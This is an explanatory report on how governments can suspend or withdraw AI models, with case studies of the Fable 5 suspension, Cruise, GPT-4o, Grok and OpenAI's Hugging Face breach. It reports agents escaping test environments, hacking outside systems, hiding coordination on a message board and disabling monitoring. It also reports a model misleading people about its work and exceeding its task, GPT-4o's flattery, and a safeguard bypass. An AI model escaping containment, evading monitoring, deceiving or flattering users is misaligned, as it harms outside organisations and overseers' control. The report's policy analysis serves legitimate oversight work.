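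Confidentiality would protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can publish a useful report without identifying the pilot, but a detailed report about an AI model would usually identify the company that made it. Developers would therefore need a promise of leniency more than anonymity, although anonymity could still protect their employees.

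A regulator may struggle to punish firms and learn from them through the same system. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), however, cites European aviation, which combines a duty to report with protection for the person reporting. It suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI law and warns that firms may report too little if they fear exposing their intellectual property.

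Leniency is easiest to defend for near misses, because nobody has been hurt. Near misses are also the most plentiful source of information. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes protecting AI firms from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses. Such a scheme would need careful design, because a firm could report a danger to gain protection and then do nothing about it.

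These ideas are still mostly proposals. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Employees and outside researchers

When a company hides a danger, its employees may still report it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblower cases from several industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years.

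Beri and Baker recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, anonymous channels and a reward of perhaps 10% to 30% of any resulting fine. Their sample includes only people whose reports had some effect, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent or were ignored. A reward based on fines would do little for an employee who reports that the company has avoided running a test, unless the law required the test.

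Employees can report only what someone inside the company has noticed. Outside researchers can look for dangers the company has chosen not to study, and this is easier with AI than with drugs. Showing that Vioxx caused heart attacks required a large trial or many medical records, but anyone with access to an AI model can try to get past its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Dangers that appear only inside the company or in rare circumstances are harder for outsiders to find.

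Outside testing makes it riskier for the firm to stay ignorant. In the example of the hidden danger, suppose outside researchers raise the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%. Staying ignorant then costs the firm an average of $6 million instead of $3 million. The firm would now run its own test and report the result as long as reporting a danger cost it less than $55 million, up from $25 million before.

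## Who can order an AI model off the market?

When outsiders discover a danger in an AI model, it leads to a suspension only if somebody has the power to order one. The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose AI models in the European Union since August 2, 2026. In the United States, no statute gives a federal agency a general power to withdraw unsafe AI models. The government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

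| Power | Who decides | What has to be shown | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Offer binding commitments, put its case, go to court |
| EU: urgent order that keeps a model off the market | The Commission | A risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | Put its case afterwards if there is no time before |
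| EU: withdraw or recall an AI product built on the developer's own model | The AI Office, part of the Commission | A breach of the AI Act | Offer binding commitments, go to court |
| EU: withdraw or recall most other AI products | National authorities | A risk and a breach of the AI Act | Correct the fault, usually within 15 working days |
| US: export controls | The Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no agreed standard for AI models | Mostly negotiate |

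### The Commission's power over models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, the finished product people use, such as a chatbot. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

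*Article 93* lets the European Commission make three kinds of request of a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the developer to meet its basic legal duties, such as keeping documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Or it may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also gets the product back from users or disables it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can do both at once, but nobody can reliably recall a model that people have downloaded.

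Only the Commission's request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation. On a literal reading of the law, the Commission therefore needs less evidence to ask for a withdrawal than to ask for a risk to be reduced. Courts would probably require more evidence for a withdrawal than the text does, because EU measures have to be proportionate, but the power is too new for them to have settled the point.

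The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is one reason to start an evaluation. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow testers as much access as the developer's own staff have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do. Like tests by outside researchers, these evaluations make it riskier for a developer to stay ignorant of problems with its model.

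A developer that deliberately or negligently ignores a "request" under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a firm that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, 3% of worldwide turnover is about eight weeks of EU revenue. Paying the fine could therefore cost less than a long withdrawal, though a firm that defied the Commission could expect further trouble.

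In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. A developer can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. This makes the threat of withdrawal milder, but it also gives a developer less reason to hide a danger that it can repair.

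On September 11, 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Until then, the Commission had mainly used its new powers to demand information from more than 30 developers. The demands concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Regnier reminded developers of the power to recall models, but he did not name a model or an incident that would lead to a recall.

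It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a developer has not yet released. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Commission cannot order the withdrawal of a model that is not yet on the market, so it would have to rely on the developer's duty to reduce risks, if that duty applies before release.

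### Urgent orders, appeals and return

In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A model can be dangerous without its developer having broken a rule, but the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad, so the Commission could often argue that a dangerous model shows a breach.

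Developers have the same procedural rights as makers of other products, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under those rights, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and give the developer at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

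Fines take longer because the Commission first sends its preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU treaties, a developer can also ask the courts to annul a binding order, but the order normally stays in force while the courts decide.

Article 93 sets no deadline or procedure for returning a model to the market. The developer would probably have to repair the model and offer commitments that satisfy the European Commission. The Commission's procedural rules also let it reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

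### AI products and the delayed high-risk rules

The EU has a separate procedure for finished AI products, described in the European Commission's *Article 79*. If a national authority has good reason to think that a product threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the product complies with the Act. If the product doesn't comply, the authority tells the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. A firm that fails to act faces a provisional national ban. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the product breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified.

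This procedure has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, but many of the requirements it would enforce do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the main duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems in the first group already on sale by December 2, 2027 will generally be exempt from these duties unless the developer substantially modifies them afterwards. That gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, which could include safety improvements.

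The amendments reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the AI Office sole power to supervise most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as its own chatbot, and to withdraw or recall them. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

If a firm disobeys, the AI Office can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. After about seven months, these payments could exceed the 3% maximum fine for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. Article 101 mentions daily penalties for model developers but sets no rate, so firms may face more pressure to remove a chatbot than the model behind it.

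### Duties to report incidents

A regulator that acts on incidents needs to know about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most serious disruptions, such as those to critical infrastructure. A developer therefore cannot wait to report until it understands the cause, as the device managers in the recall experiment often wanted to. It must also tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could obscure what went wrong.

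The authority then has seven days to take "appropriate measures". That is much faster than the median lag of six years for drugs, but the measures need not include a withdrawal. The postponement covers only the Act's third chapter, and the reporting duty is in the ninth. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the third chapter, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

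Developers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI has filed one over its agents' use of an Austrian website as a message board, but that the Commission would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the report was late.

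In the United States, the main duties to report AI incidents come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both states can fine developers that break these rules, but neither law creates a procedure for withdrawing an unsafe model. An incident report could still lead to a suspension if it prompted the federal government to use export controls.

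### What the US government can do

The order against Fable 5 was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. American citizens could legally have kept using it, but Anthropic cut everyone off because it could not check users' nationality in time.

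Export controls are a poor substitute for a power to withdraw models on safety grounds. An American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can, and a model that causes accidents is dangerous whoever uses it. A developer could also prepare for the next order by building a system to check users' nationality, which would help it lose fewer customers in a suspension without making its model any safer.

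A developer has little chance of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional challenges and negotiation. Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Without those details, a firm will struggle to dispute the evidence or know what repair would be enough.

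President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not give agencies new power to order an AI model off the market. An executive order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted. Among other things, the order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give the government early access to its most capable models for testing, but these commitments are voluntary.

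The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Audits may uncover dangers, but the accord gives no auditor or agency the legal power to stop a model's sale. Regulators of cars or medical devices can act against AI inside those products, but no equivalent regulator covers general-purpose models.

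### Proposals for new powers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. The government could then act before a model reached the market, which the EU's withdrawal power does not allow. Leading developers would also have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

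The waiting period would give developers and evaluators time to look for dangers, but it would not by itself reward prevention, because a careful developer would wait as long as a careless one. It could do so if good evidence of safety shortened the wait, or if evaluators could extend it when they found a problem.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Meyers and de Streel acknowledge in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) that rules can protect established firms by making it harder for others to enter the market. Anthropic could more easily afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators than a start-up could. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because a wait would delay the firms with the strongest models,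 including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up.

### Planning for an unclear trigger

The Fable 5 order gave developers reason to doubt that safety spending makes suspension less likely. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the repair. If so, it is hard to see how spending much more on safety would have prevented the suspension. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, and the government may have had reasons it did not publish, but other developers cannot learn from those.

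Developers may also be unsure which dangers the regulator will act on. Take the firm from the earlier worked example, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose several kinds of incident are possible, each with a 20% probability, and the firm must pay separately to prevent each kind. The regulator acts on only one kind, and the firm considers each kind equally likely to be the one. If an incident of that kind happens, there is a 40% chance of an immediate suspension that costs the firm 1,000.

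| Kinds of incident that could be the trigger | Expected penalty for each kind | Spending on each kind | Total spending | Probability of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 28 | 28 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 14 | 28 | 10% |
| Three | 133 | 6 | 17 | 15% |
| Four | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With four possible triggers, the firm spends nothing on precautions, because no single precaution is likely enough to be the one needed. The regulator is as willing to act as it was with one trigger.

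However, a little uncertainty about which kind of incident triggers a withdrawal can reduce the expected number of incidents. If there are two kinds and the firm knows which one is the trigger, it cuts the probability of that kind to 5% and leaves the other at 20%. If it has to guess, it cuts both to 10%, so the expected number of incidents falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With three kinds, uncertainty no longer reduces the expected number, and with four it increases it. A vague rule also makes it harder for a firm to meet the letter of the law and ignore everything else, as companies did with the exemption for encrypted data.

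A firm that cannot tell which precautions count may spend money on other protection, such as lobbying or closer relations with officials. Some of this could make its models safer, for example if it gives government testers early access. But a well-connected developer could become less likely to face suspension than a more careful rival.

Agreeing in advance on how serious a safeguard bypass has to be would make the trigger clearer. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things.

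The companies plan to use the scale to decide how quickly they respond, but no government has said what score would lead to a suspension. Officials would also have reason to check a scale designed by the firms it would be used to judge, and it would not help with other dangers, such as agents that escape a test. For these, Meyers and de Streel suggest a broader approach in which regulators talk to firms before launch and publish guidance that protects those that follow it. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project.) This protection would give firms more reason to be careful, because careful firms would face a lower risk of suspension. It would need an exception for unforeseen dangers, because otherwise a regulator could not suspend a compliant developer's model that turned out to be dangerous.

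## What happened when AI systems were suspended?

Before June 2026, governments had interrupted AI products only locally. Italy, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), the order against Fable 5 appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

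### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

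Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the order that led it to shut off both versions for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

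*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the model. There is a reasonable case for acting so fast, because a complete bypass would have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. After three days nobody could be sure how much further the Amazon technique would go, and stopping access gave the government time to find out.

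Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's results are right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could use Kimi K2.7 whatever the US government decided about Fable 5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests.

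Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also objected to the standard behind the suspension. Developers cannot yet make a model that resists every bypass, so Anthropic had aimed to make bypasses either narrow, with each one unlocking little, or very hard to find. No tester had found a *universal* bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did support giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

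The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer on better terms with the administration would have received the same order for the same bypass.

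On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after going offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, for a limited group, which suggests that officials worried more about who could use the model than about its capabilities.

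### What Anthropic spent before and after

Before the launch, Anthropic had spent a good deal on safeguards and doubled the staff who worked on them. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic also set its *classifiers*, the smaller AI systems that filter requests, to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help detect bypasses, a policy it says carries "real costs" with customers.

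No government had yet suspended a leading model when Anthropic made these choices. Anthropic may still have feared a suspension order, since it had spent weeks discussing AI security with officials. But it also had reason to fear that someone would use its model for a serious cyberattack.

After the order, Anthropic added its new classifier for the Amazon technique, began work on the shared severity scale, and opened its reporting programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws. It also set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of bypasses. It promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

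The new classifier was the most direct response to the order, but it probably removed little danger. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have led to something worse, but Anthropic denies this. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about restricted coding and basic biology questions that Fable 5 would not answer, though other safeguards may have caused some of these problems.

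The reporting programme has a better chance of reducing risk, because an outsider may find a serious bypass before an attacker does. The threat of suspension might discourage a developer from running such a search, but Anthropic had good reasons to run one anyway. Outsiders such as Amazon's researchers would look for bypasses whether or not Anthropic invited them, and the company had just shown that it could repair a bypass in under three weeks. Researchers who use the programme also tell Anthropic first, which gives it time to prepare a repair before it notifies the government.

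Officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the government still suspended it three days later. Earlier government access could reveal dangers before the public is exposed to them, but more access will help only if testers find what they missed last time, or if the officials who issue orders listen to the testers.

The severity scale does not make a model safer by itself, but Anthropic promises to start work on the worst bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The scale also serves Anthropic's interest in avoiding another suspension over a bypass it considers minor, though a developer that spends time on trivial bypasses does have less time for dangerous ones.

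### What the order meant for OpenAI

The suspension of Fable 5 at first helped OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 on the leading tests of AI ability, and its removal left GPT-5.5 as the best model available, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*.

On June 26, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, offered them only to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It released them more widely in July. OpenAI said it did not want such control to become usual. Nobody had reported an incident with these models, so the restriction was closer to approval before sale than to a suspension. A developer that expects a check before every launch has reason to prepare for what the testers will examine, but may have less to fear from a sudden order afterwards.

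### Cruise: a suspension that became an exit

The longest AI suspension so far involved Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM) that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and Cruise agreed. This reduction was much like the partial downsizing that Biais and colleagues recommend, but a worse accident followed within two months.

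On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video only up to the initial stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but poor internet connections had interrupted it and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

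Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November, it recalled 950 cars to update their software so they would stay still after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, it appointed a new head of safety and resumed driving in Phoenix with people at the wheel.

After the suspension, Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver. In December 2024, GM stopped funding its robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and cost of expanding the business. The suspension had made these problems worse, since Cruise earned almost nothing for over a year while its rival Waymo kept expanding. But Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the crash, so GM might have stopped funding the robotaxis anyway.

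The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines for its incomplete reports, which came to just over $2 million in total, paid to two regulators and the US Justice Department. Cruise's engineers had repaired how the cars behaved after a crash, but they could do little about regulators' loss of trust in what the company told them. GM's exit also ended Cruise's safety work on robotaxis, so the suspension removed a danger but did not lead to a safer robotaxi from Cruise.

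### Two faults that developers could switch off

OpenAI voluntarily reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, including a plan to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

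Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released it because its formal tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Afterwards, it said it would add such tests and treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. The rollback did OpenAI little harm because customers could keep using the older version.

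Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused more direct harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia the day after, and the Philippines within a week.

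On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But when Reuters journalists tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images of some people, even after the journalists told it that those people did not consent. All three countries had restored access by early February, Indonesia on the condition that it could block Grok again.

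It is hard to say how much the three blocks contributed. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and California had also opened inquiries or threatened action, and those markets were probably worth more to xAI. The company changed Grok even in countries that had never blocked it. A block in a small market may therefore have helped draw attention to the problem without costing xAI much in sales.

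### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. Its agents escaped from their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

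OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a security tool flagged the message board, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity disabled part of OpenAI's system. Engineers repaired it and restarted the tests, and the agents rebuilt the message board within days. OpenAI recognised what was happening only on July 19 and 20, about eight weeks after the first warning and several days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

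The break-in did not lead to the suspension of any product. The White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI disclosed its role (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

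One reason is that a government had little to take off the market. An internal research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release, carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI itself locked away that model's weights. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI released in July, also took part by repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page.

OpenAI had tested the agents without many of the protections that its customers' versions have. It later found in a test that the usual ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around it. That is a fair reason to leave GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. But a developer comparing the two cases could conclude that a minor bypass in a released model is more likely to bring a suspension than a real break-in by a model under test. The threat of suspension would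 then give the developer more reason to protect its products than to secure its laboratory.

### What OpenAI paused and what it changed

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

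The most useful change was probably to monitoring. OpenAI already had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

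The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This substantial, continuing safety investment addresses the fault that let the break-in go unnoticed. By comparison, experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

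OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On August 7, it had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. Its staff may also have influenced the decision. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

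Anthropic reached a different conclusion after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which staff had accidentally given them internet access. In August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had commercial reasons both to appear careful and to keep releasing models.

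### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He claims this was both unfair competition and a *public nuisance*, the legal term for interfering with rights the public shares. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

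Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices. He also wants repayment for people who lost money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, and $5 billion if it found that the company had misled a million customers and counted each customer instead.

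According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

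For the independent investigation, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included much of the attack, but not the warnings in May and June that OpenAI had failed to act on.

The lawsuit could lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own reports, among them an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so publishing less is risky too. The outcome may show whether disclosing or withholding is riskier. If the court treats full disclosure as a reason for leniency, the case could encourage developers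 to report incidents, even though Bonta is using OpenAI's own reports against it.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had reportedly planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had or had not done. The model also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

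OpenAI withheld the model before any customer had used it, so this was a non-release rather than a suspension. The case is still useful because internal testing found the danger before the public did, and OpenAI gave up a product as a result. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports a statement by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up as soon as it meets an obstacle. Training too hard for persistence may produce agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but a model trained to be too cautious may find no buyers.

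In 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. It may have learned from the earlier mistake or from the break-in, but the new model's faults were also more serious than flattery, and the company was under much more pressure. California had announced its investigation in September. OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had entered an Australian health statistics website and US government sites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new model to sell.

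### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Response and speed | Duration | Later safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A taxi dragged a pedestrian, and regulators received an incomplete account | California suspended its driverless permits after 22 days | Driverless service never resumed, and GM ended funding after almost 14 months | Software repair, new safety chief, tests with human drivers |
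| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | OpenAI began a rollback three days after the full release | The update did not return | Tests for flattery, more reasons to block a launch |
| Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Three countries blocked it after about two to three weeks | About one to three weeks | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
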